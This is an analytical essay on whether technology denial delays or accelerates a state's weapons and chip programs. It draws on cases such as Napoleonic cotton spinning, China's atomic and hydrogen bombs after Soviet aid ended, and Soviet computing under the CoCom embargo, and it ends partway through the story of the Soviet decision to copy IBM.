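# Does denying technology to a state speed up its own weapons and chip programs?

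## What denial and indigenization mean, and how to tell delay from acceleration

Technology denial means withholding goods, tools, know-how or experts from a state to limit what it can do. Since 1945 governments have used it against nuclear weapons and rocket programs, computer industries and, most recently, makers of artificial intelligence chips. Much of it is discriminatory denial, which bars some states from technology that others may have or buy. The excluded state can give up, look for another seller or smuggle. It can also indigenize, which means replacing the foreign goods, tools and know-how with domestic ones.

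People who study denial disagree about its usual result. Some argue that a state that can no longer buy a technology has to learn to build it, and ends up a producer that its former suppliers can't control. Others argue that the excluded state may eventually build the technology, but later, at greater cost and with worse products, so the denying states stay ahead in the meantime. *Export Controls and Innovation in Sanctioned Countries* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) quotes a recent version of each argument. Gina Raimondo, then US Commerce Secretary, argued in 2024 that controls on China were working because Chinese technology was still years behind. The analyst Dan Wang judged in 2025 that American restrictions had, on net, accelerated China's drive to innovate.

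Whether denial delayed or accelerated a state's program depends on what that state would have achieved, and when, if nobody had denied it technology. China tested an atomic bomb in 1964, five years after the Soviet Union ended its nuclear help. Those dates alone don't show whether the test came sooner or later than it would have if Soviet engineers had stayed.

### The instruments

CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, was the longest-lived instrument of denial in the Cold War. From 1949 to 1994, the United States, most of its NATO allies and Japan used it to agree on lists of goods to keep from the Soviet bloc and China. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a study of CoCom's lessons for present controls on China, points out that it was never based on a treaty. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement of 1996, is looser still. It has 42 participating countries,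 names no target and lets each member make its own export decisions.

The Nuclear Suppliers Group began with seven states in 1974, largely in response to India's first nuclear test, and had 48 by 2025. Its members follow common guidelines on nuclear exports, which *Non-Proliferation, Nuclear Technology and Peaceful Uses* (Maletta, Bromley and Brockmann, 2025) describes as voluntary and not legally binding. The Missile Technology Control Regime, which the G7 governments announced in 1987, takes the same approach to rockets and drones, especially those able to carry 500 kilograms for 300 kilometers. The United States alone runs the Entity List, the Commerce Department's list of foreign organizations to which controlled exports need a license.

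The nuclear and missile groups are supply-side controls. They restrict access to technology to limit the spread of weapons, but they don't directly address a state's desire for weapons.

### What could speed a program up, and what slows it

The economic case for acceleration starts with the home market. A domestic producer whose goods are worse and more expensive than imports has few customers, so it gets little practice. When the foreign seller has to leave, its customers must buy from the domestic firm. This gives the firm revenue and a chance to learn by doing, which means building skill and lowering costs in ways that are possible only by running a production line and fixing what goes wrong. Economists have long made the same argument for tariffs that protect infant industries.

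Denial can also lead a government to give a project higher priority. A chip plant that looked like a poor investment becomes a matter of national security, and the government gives it more money, engineers and political attention. India's space agency is an often-cited example. The Indian think tank Takshashila Institution (2026) argues that when the Missile Technology Control Regime cut the agency off from key propulsion and launch technologies, the agency developed workarounds and came to compete worldwide on price.

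Resentment may help keep such a project going. The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises its parties peaceful nuclear energy "without discrimination", and Maletta and colleagues report that many developing states regard the Nuclear Suppliers Group as a cartel that breaks this promise. Mistrust can have the same effect without any grievance. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an analysis of export controls on frontier AI, argues that a capability under one state's control "generates duplication even among friends", because no assurance of continued supply is ever fully credible. But all this is evidence about motive, and a government that badly wants independence may still lack the means to get it quickly.

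The chief obstacle is tacit knowledge, which people acquire by doing a job and cannot fully write down. The classic official statement of this is the Defense Science Board's *An Analysis of Export Control of U.S. Technology* (1976), which a task force under J. Fred Bucy of Texas Instruments wrote for the Pentagon. The task force studied airframes, jet engines, instruments and solid-state devices, and ranked 17 ways technology passes from one country to another. Turnkey factories, which the foreign builder hands over ready to run, and licenses with extensive teaching ranked at the top for all four industries. Sales of products without maintenance and operating data ranked near the bottom. The task force considered taking a product apart "rarely an effective technique" for discovering current methods of design and manufacture. It conceded that its ranking was arbitrary, and most of its industry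 members came from firms that stood to gain from freer product sales. Still, the four industry panels worked independently and agreed closely.

Missing inputs are a second source of delay. A factory may have nearly every machine it needs but be unable to run as intended because it lacks one. The Defense Science Board called such machines "keystone" equipment. Costs also rise, because the excluded state pays smugglers, buys from second-best suppliers, or makes in small batches what others make in large ones. Its engineers spend years on problems that engineers elsewhere have already solved, which keeps them from other work.

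The task force also drew three paths that a country's capability might follow. On the steep "teaching path", a country with a reasonable industrial base has active foreign help. On the "nominal gain path", a country with a similar base and research spending comparable to America's advances without imported technology. The "slow advance path" is for countries with little infrastructure and no help. In this model, denial moves a state from the teaching path to one of the other two. The acceleration claim is that a state can advance faster because it has lost foreign help, and none of the three paths represents that case.

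It does, however, give a reason not to treat catching up as proof of acceleration. A follower benefits from the general spread of knowledge as well as its own efforts, while the leader has only its own efforts. The gap should therefore narrow somewhat with or without denial.

### Using and making

Much of the disagreement goes away once we distinguish using a technology from making it. Here, using a technology means having the capability by any route, including imports, while making it means being able to produce it at home. Denying finished goods delays use because the state can no longer buy them, but it may advance domestic production by removing foreign competitors from the home market. Denying production tools and teaching tends to delay both.

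Cotton spinning was subject to both kinds of denial. Britain mechanized it in the late eighteenth century and, until 1843, prohibited the export of spinning machines and the emigration of skilled workers. *Temporary Protection and Technology Adoption* (Juhász, 2015) describes what followed in France. The French had blueprints and industrial spies, and their government paid the wages of at least 100 foreign machine builders, but they lacked wide access to people who had run such machines for years. In 1790 France had an estimated 900 spinning jennies and Britain had 18,000. By the start of Napoleon's blockade, French machine-spun yarn cost at least twice as much in Paris as the British equivalent did in London.

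The finished goods then became scarce, as war disrupted trade from 1803 and Napoleon barred British goods from the Continent in 1806. The ban was French policy rather than British denial, but it affected French spinners much as if their foreign competitors had withdrawn. Between 1803 and 1812, the number of mechanized spindles in the French Empire rose from 380,000 to about 1.4 million.

A national total like that could have many causes, so Juhász compared regions. Smugglers still brought in British yarn despite the blockade, mostly through southern Europe. This lengthened the route from London a great deal for northern France and much less for the south. Spinning capacity grew most where the route had lengthened most, and it stagnated or declined in parts of the south. Wool spinning and leather tanning, which traded less with Britain and had no new machines to adopt, showed no such pattern.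 The gain in cotton spinning also lasted, as each extra spindle that protection had produced by 1812 was associated with about three more in 1840.

French weavers paid more for yarn during the blockade. In one northern department, machine-spun yarn sold for two to three times the earlier London price. French machine spinning still advanced, even though Britain continued to ban machines and workers from leaving. That ban had slowed the French but not stopped them. It is uncertain how far this result applies to harder technologies. Spinning machines were cheap, most of those in France were probably still hand-powered, and Napoleon's spinners had far fewer missing inputs to replace than a modern chipmaker does.

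### Four measures and an invented example

Use and production can move in opposite directions, so a single verdict of "it worked" or "it backfired" leaves out too much. Four measures apply to every case that follows.

- The date of first capability is when the excluded state first had a working bomb, rocket or chip of its own.
- The frontier gap is how far its best product lagged the world's best, in years or in performance.
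- Volume and cost concern how many it could make and at what price, since one working prototype is a long way from an arsenal or an industry.
- Remaining dependence is what it still needed from foreigners, such as machine tools, materials, designs or spare parts.

The frontier gap should be measured along with the date because denying states usually care about relative position, and an excluded state can improve every year while still falling further behind. CISSM (2023), a research center at the University of Maryland, says the main aim of US export controls in the Cold War was to maximize Western power relative to that of the communist countries.

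An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. Suppose a state with access to foreign suppliers starts with a total supply of 100 units of some good a year, 10 of them made domestically, and both total supply and domestic output grow 20 percent annually. Under denial, imports fall to zero and domestic output, sheltered and subsidized, grows 60 percent a year instead.

| Year | Total supply with access | Domestic output with access | Domestic output under denial |
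|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 10 | 10 |
| 1 | 120 | 12 | 16 |
| 4 | 207 | 21 | 66 |
| 8 | 430 | 43 | 429 |
| 11 | 743 | 74 | 1,759 |

Making is ahead from the first year, 16 units against 12. Use is behind for eight. The crossing point comes from setting 10 × 1.6ᵗ equal to 100 × 1.2ᵗ and solving for t:

t = ln(10) / ln(1.6/1.2) ≈ 8 years

Here 10 is the ratio of total supply to domestic output at the start, and 1.6/1.2 is the ratio of the two yearly growth factors. In year 4, an observer who counts domestic output will correctly report that denial has tripled it, while one who counts total supply will correctly report that denial has cut it by two-thirds. In year 8, yearly supply catches up with what it would have been without denial, but cumulative supply since the start does not catch up until year 11.

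The result is very sensitive to the growth rate. At 40 percent instead of 60, the crossing takes about 15 years, and at 20 percent or less it never happens. Sixty percent is a demanding assumption because output would have to grow 43-fold in eight years. If each domestic unit does only half the work of a foreign one, the starting ratio doubles to 20 and the wait grows to more than ten years. Smuggling and stockpiles reduce the early loss of use, but they may also weaken the protection from foreign competition that was supposed to help domestic producers.

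### Two traps

Studying only the states that overcame denial can understate how often it works. China's bomb and India's rockets are famous because they succeeded. If ten states face the same restrictions and eight abandon their programs, a history of the other two will make denial look futile or even helpful. States that never started because they could see they would not get the parts are even harder to count. A better method is to list the states that were denied technology and trace what happened to each. Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, partly did this, using the history of uranium centrifuges in twenty countries. Kemp concluded that nearly all states can now build a basic centrifuge without foreign help, so policy may have to focus again on why states want weapons. This sample of countries that developed centrifuges is much wider than a handful of famous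 successes, but it can still miss countries that denial discouraged from starting.

The other mistake is to credit denial with a program that had already begun. This is easy to do with Chinese chips, and two papers from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, read the case rather differently. *China's Localization Drive in Semiconductors Gains Impetus from Allied Chip Export Controls* presents the controls as having inadvertently made China's push for autonomy more urgent. *The True Impact of Allied Export Controls* stresses how much came earlier. A Chinese state plan of 2006 already called for self-sufficiency in semiconductors, and a 2015 roadmap set dated targets for replacing foreign chipmaking equipment. The present era of US controls began in April 2018, with those on the telecommunications firm ZTE. China also came to dominate solar cells,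 which were not under US export controls.

In the invented example, the question is whether domestic output would have grown 60 percent a year even if the state had kept access to imports. If so, it would have displaced imports by year 8 anyway. Denial would not have increased domestic production, and it would have deprived the state of most of its supply in the early years.

A program that began before a restriction may still be partly a response to denial, because states and firms react to threats as well as to rules. CSIS reports that in 2019, when no significant US control yet applied to the Chinese memory maker YMTC, the company and its suppliers had more than 800 people working full time on removing American technology. They did so because they feared future denial. CSIS accepts that the controls increased China's desire for self-reliance, but not that greater desire proves faster indigenization.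 It seems right to put the burden of proof on those who claim that denial sped up indigenization.

An excluded state may lag for reasons of its own, so those who think denial delays its programs also need to show that denial caused the lag. A 1986 CIA report estimated that the Soviet chip industry was eight to nine years behind the American one. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2025), the agency judged export controls only "possibly" a factor in that gap and attributed more of it to problems with Soviet production and management.

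## China's atomic bomb and the end of Soviet help, 1954 to 1967

Before China lost Soviet help, Britain lost nuclear help from its own ally, the United States. British scientists had worked on the American bomb during the Second World War, but in 1946 the US Congress passed the McMahon Act, which barred the American government from sharing nuclear weapons information with other countries. Clement Attlee's government decided in January 1947 to build a British bomb, and Britain tested one off the coast of Australia in October 1952. Close cooperation resumed in 1958, after Britain had also tested a hydrogen bomb. The act did not stop Britain, whose scientists had brought home much of what they learned in the wartime project. It probably delayed them, since they had to rediscover things that American colleagues could have told them.

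China, too, lost its foreign help only after learning a good deal from it. The fullest account is *Between Aid and Restriction*, by the historians Shen and Xia (2012), which draws on Chinese and Russian archives and interviews with participants.

### The six agreements

Mao Zedong asked the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev for help with nuclear weapons in October 1954. The request surprised Khrushchev, who answered that Soviet bombs already protected China and that the money would do more good in the Chinese economy. He then offered a small research reactor. Shen and Xia think he made even this offer only because he wanted Mao's support in the struggle to succeed Stalin. On 15 January 1955 the Chinese leadership approved a weapons program. Mao told the meeting that with Soviet assistance China had to succeed, but could also succeed "even if we do it ourselves".

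China and the Soviet Union signed six nuclear agreements between 1955 and 1958. Two covered uranium prospecting and mining, one covered nuclear physics, two covered building a nuclear industry, and one covered nuclear weapons research and production.

The weapons agreement of 15 October 1957 went much further than the others, as Soviet documents for China had never mentioned weapons before. Shen and Xia read it as Khrushchev returning a favour to Mao, who had backed him that June when rivals tried to remove him. The Soviet Union promised a teaching model of an atomic bomb with its blueprints, sample missiles, help with a test site, and equipment for enriching uranium, which means raising the share of the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. The two usual materials for a bomb are enriched uranium and plutonium, which is made in reactors. A follow-up agreement in September 1958 scheduled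 the industrial projects for completion in 1959 or 1960.

China caused some of the early delay itself. In July 1957 Nie Rongzhen, the marshal who oversaw the program, wrote to Premier Zhou Enlai that China had still not decided what its industry should do after producing enriched uranium. The next month the foreign ministry asked the Soviets to delay delivering equipment.

### What Soviet specialists taught and what they held back

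Much of the Soviet help consisted of whole installations and people to teach their use, the kind of help the Defense Science Board later ranked as most effective. Between July 1955 and the end of 1959, 233 Soviet experts worked on the initial design and construction of China's nuclear plants, and about 260 Chinese received training in nuclear engineering and design. Counts of all the Soviet specialists in the program range from 640, in Russian sources, to the "more than 1,000" that a former Chinese vice minister remembered. Chinese physicists also worked at the joint research institute at Dubna, near Moscow, and China paid a fifth of its costs. One of them, Wang Ganchang, recalled that when the Chinese didn't know something, their Soviet colleagues would tell them.

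China's missile program shows how quickly Soviet help could produce results. The Soviet Union sent R-2 missiles, which its own army had already retired, and 103 specialists to teach Chinese soldiers to operate them. 1,357 soldiers had completed the training by July 1958. China launched its first short-range ballistic missile on 5 November 1960, about ten weeks after the last Soviet nuclear specialists went home.

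Soviet teaching about the bomb itself was narrower. Weapons designers from the Soviet center at Arzamas-16 lectured in China in the summer of 1958, but each could speak only about the part of a 1951 design he had been responsible for. Soviet leaders rejected a proposal to share a more advanced device. Many advisers did not know what they were allowed to share, and a 1957 report to the Soviet leadership complained that some, fearing punishment, told the Chinese only what had already appeared in newspapers. In 1959 the commander of the Soviet rocket forces told a general leaving for China to discuss only equipment the Chinese already had. Nie concluded that the Soviet Union wanted China to copy "third line or outdated equipment" and stay well behind.

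Austin Jersild, who translated minutes of the 1957 talks for the Wilson Center's *Sharing the Bomb among Friends*, points out that on many practical matters Chinese officials preferred finished products to learning how to make them. An officer of the Chinese General Staff told the Soviet side that the "best alternative" would be a ready-made guided missile able to carry an atomic bomb.

### From the letter of June 1959 to the last departures

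In August 1958 China, without consulting Moscow, began shelling Jinmen, an island that Taiwan held. Khrushchev publicly promised China nuclear protection, but he now feared that Mao would drag him into a war with the United States. A smaller quarrel over an American-made Sidewinder missile made things worse. A Taiwanese aircraft had fired the missile, which landed unexploded in China, and the Soviet military wanted to examine it. The Chinese put them off for months, then handed it over badly reassembled and without its heat-seeking sensor. Khrushchev decided that the later China mastered atomic technology, the better.

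Soviet officials stalled at first. They asked the Chinese to build a secure storeroom for the model bomb, then found fault with it. According to a Russian oral history, the model and its documents sat under guard in sealed railway cars for about half a year, pending an order to ship them.

Instead, the Soviet Central Committee wrote to its Chinese counterpart on 20 June 1959. The Wilson Center Digital Archive's *Letter from the Communist Party of the Soviet Union Central Committee* (1959) gives the full text. The Soviet leaders said they would withhold the sample bomb and the design data for now, because they were negotiating a nuclear test ban in Geneva and Western governments might abandon the talks if they learned of the transfer. Soviet experts would keep helping China build its nuclear industry and produce bomb material. The letter argued that this work would take at least two more years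 and that China would have no use for the data before then.

This denial was partial and supposedly temporary, but the Chinese government later claimed that Moscow had unilaterally annulled the 1957 agreement, according to *Paper Tigers and Nuclear Teeth*, a Cold War-era article in *The China Quarterly*. Shen and Xia think Khrushchev at first meant the denial only as a warning. In February 1959 his government, though still angry about the Sidewinder, had agreed to sell China naval vessels, missiles and the rights to manufacture them, and in September 1959 he approved sending six more specialists in military technology.

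The rest of the help ended over the following year. After Chinese and Soviet leaders quarreled heatedly in October 1959, Soviet officials delayed or refused every Chinese request about the nuclear program. In June 1960 Moscow recalled its experts from the Institute of Atomic Energy in Beijing. The five specialists installing equipment at the Lanzhou enrichment plant left on 8 July, and all the others in the nuclear industry had gone by 23 August. They took important blueprints with them, although a few quietly left documents for their Chinese colleagues.

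The Soviet Union had promised to help build 30 nuclear projects. By September 1960, nine were complete and another nine had shut down entirely because the Soviet equipment and materials never came. The other 12 fell between these two outcomes, and Shen and Xia report that engineers who had not yet mastered the key technology often had to start over.

### Finishing the work alone

China's nuclear plants were at very different stages when Soviet support stopped. According to China's official nuclear history of 1987, quoted in *Reconsidering "Eternal Brotherhood"* (Ichikawa, 2019), the Lanzhou enrichment plant was "basically completed", but workers at the plutonium reactor had only just dug out the site and poured concrete for the base. A decision on the plant that would extract plutonium from the reactor's fuel was still pending.

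China concentrated on uranium enrichment, the route that was further along. The Lanzhou plant produced its first highly enriched uranium in January 1964, according to the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Chinese Nuclear Program* (2018), three years and five months after the last Soviet specialists had left. Officials suspended work on the plutonium plant and returned to it later, and it produced its first weapons-grade plutonium in September 1968, eight years after the withdrawal. The comparison between the two routes is imperfect because China chose to delay plutonium production, though it did so largely because the Soviet Union had delivered so much more for the uranium route.

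Chinese engineers still had to bring Lanzhou into operation without the people who had been installing it, and to build a plant for nuclear fuel elements on their own. A separate body, the Ninth Institute in Beijing, was responsible for designing the bomb. The government had founded it in 1958 to receive the Soviet data, and when the data did not arrive, its staff began their own research in early 1960. They submitted a preliminary theoretical design in March 1963, and the program tested the device without its nuclear material that November.

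The design was ready before the uranium, so Moscow's decision in June 1959 to withhold the sample bomb and the design data probably had little effect on the date of the first test. The loss of equipment and installers in 1960 mattered more, because the test had to wait for enriched uranium from the Lanzhou plant.

China's own policies caused other delays. In 1958 Mao launched the Great Leap Forward, a campaign to collectivize farming and force industrial growth. The famine that followed killed an estimated 20 to 30 million people. The Museum reports that research at the main weapons base slowed drastically, and that an order to make Soviet equipment "more Chinese" did further damage. By 1961 some officials doubted that China could afford to continue the program, but Mao decided that it must go on.

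In July 1961 the Central Committee gave the nuclear ministry priority for the people and supplies it needed. It transferred 86 senior scientific and industrial specialists and 92 managers to the ministry, told selected factories to fill the ministry's orders first, assigned university departments to train its recruits, and had its freight travel as military transport. The leadership had taken similar steps in April 1956, when Soviet help was growing. It then assigned the program 3,222 new graduates and transferred nearly 7,000 officials, technicians and workers to it. So although the 1961 order fits the argument that denial speeds up a project by raising its priority and bringing it money and people, the program had already received high priority before the Soviets withdrew their help. The 1961 order did deal more precisely with bottlenecks, some of which the withdrawal had created.

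China tested its first atomic bomb on 16 October 1964. The project was called 596 after the date of the Soviet letter, June 1959, and its workers wore the number on their badges.

### Why beating the eight-year plan does not show acceleration

In July 1959, weeks after the letter arrived, Zhou Enlai told the ministers responsible that China would start from scratch and develop the bomb itself in eight years. The test came after five years and three months, which can look like proof that independence made the program faster.

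The ministry's targets were more specific than Zhou's remark. They called for a breakthrough in three years, command of the technical know-how in five, and a stock of atomic bombs in eight. The first test most closely matches the five-year target, because it demonstrated that know-how. It came about three months after the five-year mark, so the program was roughly on time by that measure.

A larger problem is that the plan was itself a response to denial. The planners were estimating how long China would take with less Soviet help, so beating the estimate could only show that they had been too cautious or that the engineers had done unusually well. The engineers did do well. The plan dates from a year before the specialists left, when the Soviet leadership was still promising to help with the industry. Forecasts that assumed at least some continued help are a better guide to what would have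 happened with it.

| What | Forecast date | Who made it, and when | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| A small but complete nuclear industry | Before 1962 | Chinese ministry, March 1957 | Enriched uranium in January 1964, weapons-grade plutonium in September 1968 |
| Material for a bomb | Mid-1961 at the earliest | Soviet leadership, June 1959 | January 1964 |
| First nuclear device | 1963 most likely | US intelligence, apparently 1960 | October 1964 |
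| A stock of atomic bombs | 1967 | Chinese ministry, 1959, after the letter | First test in October 1964 |

All three forecasts that allowed for Soviet help gave earlier dates than the actual one, by one to two and a half years on the uranium route. None is very reliable. Planners tend to be optimistic, and a program with full Soviet support would have suffered from the famine too. The Soviet leaders were also arguing that their decision would do no harm, which gave them a reason to make the wait for bomb material sound long. At least one expectation from the years of aid was later. In June 1958 Mao gave China ten years to make atomic bombs, hydrogen bombs and intercontinental missiles, though that was a boast to his generals and hardly a schedule.

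The American figure comes from a document published by the National Security Archive, whose author warned that the date depended above all on the scale and pace of Soviet assistance. Consistent with this, Burr (2014), in *The United States and the Chinese Nuclear Program, 1960-1964 Part II*, reports that by 1962 US intelligence thought a first test would probably slip beyond 1963, perhaps by several years, although the Air Force disagreed. The analysts had little information. They expected a plutonium bomb and were startled that China had used uranium, because they did not believe Lanzhou had been running long enough to supply it.

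The best guess therefore seems to be that the Soviet withdrawal delayed China's first test by one to two years, though the true effect could be considerably smaller or larger. Nobody has produced a forecast from the years of full Soviet help that puts the first Chinese bomb clearly later than 1964.

### The hydrogen bomb

The hydrogen bomb better supports the view that China gained from working alone. A hydrogen bomb gets most of its power from fusing light atoms, and uses an atomic bomb to start the fusion. China tested one of 3.3 megatons on 17 June 1967, 32 months after its first atomic bomb. The same step had taken the United States more than seven years and the Soviet Union almost four. The Soviet figure may be too low, since it counts a 1953 device of an intermediate kind that China's designers did not accept as a true hydrogen bomb.

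Little direct Soviet help went into the hydrogen bomb's design. Zhang (2024) reconstructs the work in *The short march to China's hydrogen bomb* from Chinese memoirs and other published accounts. Liu Jie, the minister for the nuclear industry, asked the head of the Soviet expert team how a hydrogen bomb differed from an atomic one, and got no satisfactory answer. He concluded that Moscow would never share the technology and that China could not wait for its atomic bomb before starting on the theory. In December 1960 the ministry set up a theory group in another institute, to avoid distracting the atomic bomb's designers. The group grew to nearly 40 people, including Yu Min, later known as the father of China's hydrogen bomb.

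The Soviet knowledge the Chinese did have seems to have misled them. In 1963 the Ninth Institute, having finished its atomic bomb design, put more people on the hydrogen bomb and began from an incomplete Soviet model of the intermediate kind. Zhang could not establish how they had obtained it. After about a year they judged that it could not lead to a hydrogen bomb. Researchers then got special permission to borrow every issue of the *New York Times* and *Pravda* since 1945 from the Beijing library, and took them away, reportedly by the jeepload. They found a single sentence, which credited the American physicist Edward Teller with a brilliant idea without describing it.

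The two theory groups merged in January 1965. Liu Jie had told Zhou Enlai that the bomb might take three to five years, and Zhou had replied that five years was too long. The ministry set a target of 1968, partly because this would make China the fastest country to go from an atomic bomb to a hydrogen bomb. A first test succeeded in December 1966, and the full-scale test followed six months later.

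China's development of the hydrogen bomb was remarkable, but the 32 months between its atomic and hydrogen bomb tests are a poor measure of how long the work took. Counting from the founding of the theory group in 1960, it took six and a half years. The 32 months start from the atomic test, which a lack of uranium had delayed. If the Lanzhou uranium plant had started up two years earlier, China might have had its atomic bomb in 1962 and its hydrogen bomb still in 1967, and the interval would have looked ordinary.

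It is also hard to credit the Soviet withdrawal with the result. Moscow had never promised China a hydrogen bomb, and Liu Jie did not expect one even while Soviet experts were still in his ministry. China would have been largely alone on this part of the program anyway. Denial did help in one way, by persuading Liu to start early. The program also drew on some earlier Soviet help. Soviet experts had helped design a fuel production line at Baotou in 1958, and the enriched uranium came from Lanzhou.

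China was catching up with the United States. Its atomic bomb came 19 years after the first American one, and its hydrogen bomb less than 15 years after the American equivalent. There is much less evidence on how many weapons China produced and what they cost. Mao said in early 1965 that China would not make many atomic bombs, and Lanzhou was the only known source of bomb material until the plutonium plant began producing in 1968.

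### The dispute over Soviet aid

According to the official Chinese history, Soviet aid was inadequate and Chinese scientists and engineers built the bomb through their own efforts. Ichikawa thinks this view, which many foreign historians have accepted, gives the Soviet side too little credit. Part of the evidence is a letter from April 1954 by the minister responsible for the Soviet bomb project and its scientific head, Igor Kurchatov. They proposed giving China a reactor, particle accelerators, heavy water and uranium, so that its physics laboratories would be better equipped than France's. They wrote the letter six months before Mao made his request to Khrushchev.

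The letter proves less than Ichikawa suggests. It shows that senior people in the Soviet program wanted to help, but they were offering research equipment, and Khrushchev rather than Kurchatov decided what China got. The testimony about later deliveries is stronger evidence. Soviet veterans recalled sending machines for uranium enrichment, including a large apparatus they had dismantled at Kurchatov's own institute in Moscow. The official history doesn't mention these shipments, but Ichikawa notes that it contains a photograph of a machine closely resembling a Soviet one. The history also includes an admission that Lanzhou was nearly finished.

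Liu Yangqiong and Liu Jifeng, of China's National University of Defense Technology, examined the transfers technology by technology. According to Shen and Xia, who rely on their study, Liu and Liu concluded that the Soviet Union passed on advanced technology for the research reactor but not for the enrichment plant or its critical components. This conclusion and Ichikawa's can both be right, though they seem to contradict each other, because the Soviet Union could have delivered most of a working plant while withholding the knowledge of how to make its parts. China would then have been close to using the technology but still some way from being able to make it.

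Some claims on both sides go well beyond the evidence. *China's Nuclear Programme*, an essay that draws on Liu and Liu, argues that foreign aid hindered China in the longer term. But Soviet enrichment equipment produced the material for China's first bomb, so it is hard to see how the aid as a whole was a hindrance. The essay also cites Soviet leaders and scientists who said their help had saved China at least 15 years. Khrushchev told a Japanese delegation on 3 October 1964, thirteen days before the test, that the Soviet Union had kept no secrets from the Chinese. The restrictions on the lecturers show that this was untrue.

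Shen and Xia take a position between these. They conclude that China could not have tested a bomb in 1964 without the six agreements, that the withdrawal may have slowed China considerably, and that it did not change Mao's determination and may have strengthened it. The first two points are consistent with each other, and the dates at Lanzhou support them.

It is harder to judge whether the loss of Soviet help made China's leaders more determined. In July 1960 Nie Rongzhen wrote to Mao that Soviet pressure might "become the impetus" for developing Chinese science, but he conceded in the same report that self-reliance might take more money and, in some cases, more time. Mao said that month that if Khrushchev had handed over the advanced technology, the debt would have been difficult to repay. But both men had been determined for years. Mao had committed himself in January 1955, and in October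 1956 Nie had told his missile specialists that they would proceed with or without Soviet aid. Resentment probably mattered most, if it mattered at all, in 1961, when officials argued over whether to continue during the famine, because a program named after a Soviet insult would have been awkward to cancel. There is no direct evidence, though, that this decided the matter.

The withdrawal made a clearer difference to China's independence. In May 1958 US intelligence predicted that the Soviet Union might station nuclear weapons in China by 1962, almost certainly under Soviet control. Mao didn't want this arrangement, but continued aid would at least have kept China reliant on Soviet parts, designs and advice for longer. By 1964 China needed no foreign supplier for its bombs, and it later passed bomb technology to Pakistan.

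Aleksei Brezhnev, a secretary at the Soviet embassy in Beijing, wrote in his memoirs that withholding the model bomb had been a "blunder" that came too late to stop the Chinese program and left the Soviet Union without any leverage over it. He was surely right about the timing, since a refusal in 1957, before the enrichment equipment and most of the teachers had arrived, would have set China back far more. It is less certain that Moscow gave up much leverage, because the aid had not been securing much cooperation. In 1958 the Soviet government asked China to support a ban on making and testing nuclear weapons, and got no reply. When it asked in 1959 for China's views on the spread of such weapons, the Chinese answered that they expected the Soviet Union to deliver what it had promised.

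## Soviet computers and chips under Western embargo, 1949 to 1991

The Soviet Union had been under a Western embargo for almost ten years when it withheld its bomb design from China. The Western allies coordinated the embargo through CoCom, and it covered computers for four decades. The Soviet Union had far more scientists and factories than Mao's China, and by the late 1970s it produced more computer hardware than any country except the United States, but it still fell further behind.

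Soviet computing started well. In 1951, only two years after Britain's first stored-program electronic computer, Soviet engineers had the MESM running, the first computer in continental Europe to hold its program in electronic memory. Goodman (1979), in *Soviet Computing and Technology Transfer*, places the MESM close to the state of the art and adds that the Soviet Union was the third country to put a computer into serial production.

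### What the embargo stopped and what it let through

CoCom's industrial list covered civilian goods with military uses, including computers. A company could sell an embargoed item only if every member government agreed to an exception. The Office of Technology Assessment, which advised the US Congress, described the system in *Multilateral Export Control Policy* (1979). Members updated the technical limits every few years as the technology advanced. Cain's *Computers and the Cold War*, which draws on British and American archives, describes how slower computers could be sold to the East while faster ones stayed under strict control. The embargo therefore aimed to keep the Soviet Union some distance behind without cutting it off from computers entirely.

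Exceptions became common in the 1970s. The computer sales that CoCom approved as exceptions rose from $21 million in 1971 to $168 million in 1977. In 1977 its members refused only 31 of 1,087 requests of all kinds, and the United States objected to 30 of those 31. These figures probably make the embargo look weaker than it was, because firms that expected a refusal had little reason to apply. The CIA's *Soviet Acquisitions of Western Technology and Its National Security Implications* (1982) attributes the "overwhelming share" of the militarily significant technology that Moscow obtained to spying and illegal trade, so legal access to such technology must have been limited.

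### Zelenograd

The Soviet chip industry also began only a few years after the American one. Two American engineers built the first integrated circuits in 1958, and a plant in Riga was supplying a Soviet one by 1962. Alexander Shokin, who ran the state committee for electronics, wanted to create a new branch of industry. In 1959 he had sent specialists to the United States to study the planar process, which builds transistors into the flat surface of a silicon wafer.

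*The Zelenograd Center of Microelectronics* (Malashevich and Malashevich) recounts how Shokin won over Nikita Khrushchev. In May 1962 Shokin brought him to a Leningrad design bureau, where the director, Filipp Staros, showed him a tiny radio and a compact control computer. A decree of 8 August 1962 then established a center of five research institutes and three pilot plants in a new town near Moscow, later called Zelenograd. About 12,800 people worked there by the start of 1971.

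Staros was an American whom Physics Today (1985) identified as Alfred Sarant, an electrical engineer who had belonged to the same Communist Party cell as the executed spy Julius Rosenberg. His colleague Joel Barr had belonged to it too. According to the Computer History Museum's summary of Steven Usdin's history of the pair, they built Zelenograd with Khrushchev's support. The Malasheviches call this a distortion. They say Staros was a useful contributor who wanted to run the center, did not get the job, and hardly ever came to work as its deputy director. But one of the institute directors they quote against him also recalled that equipment from his bureau had saved two or three years. Even by the Malasheviches' account, one group under a foreign-trained engineer made a measurable difference, and the Soviet Union had very few such engineers.

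The Malasheviches stress that the embargo forced Soviet industry to make everything itself, including materials, production machines and measuring instruments, and they believe it coped well. They say Zelenograd's designs were zero to three years behind the world's best until about 1980. Its Angstrem plant made a 4-kilobit memory chip in 1975, a year after Intel, and a 64-kilobit one in 1979, about when Intel did.

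One of the two Malasheviches works for Angstrem, and American intelligence disagreed with their account. The CIA's *Soviet Computer Technology* (1985) put Soviet memory chips three to five years behind, with the 64-kilobit chip probably only in sample production by the early 1980s. The two sides disagree partly about what to count, since a pilot plant can make a good chip long before an industry can make millions. The Malasheviches concede that the Soviet Union made far too few chips. The state did not pay for enough large factories, so the pilot plants had to fill orders themselves and lost much of their capacity to develop anything new.

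### The decision to copy IBM

In 1964 IBM announced the System/360, a family of computers of different sizes that could run the same programs, so customers could move to a larger machine without rewriting their software. The Soviet Union introduced a family of its own design, the Ural-10, at about the same time. Programmers found it difficult to use, and it was poorly suited to record-keeping. Goodman doubts that Soviet factories built more than 1,000 Ural-10 machines, while IBM had built more than 35,000 System/360s by 1970.

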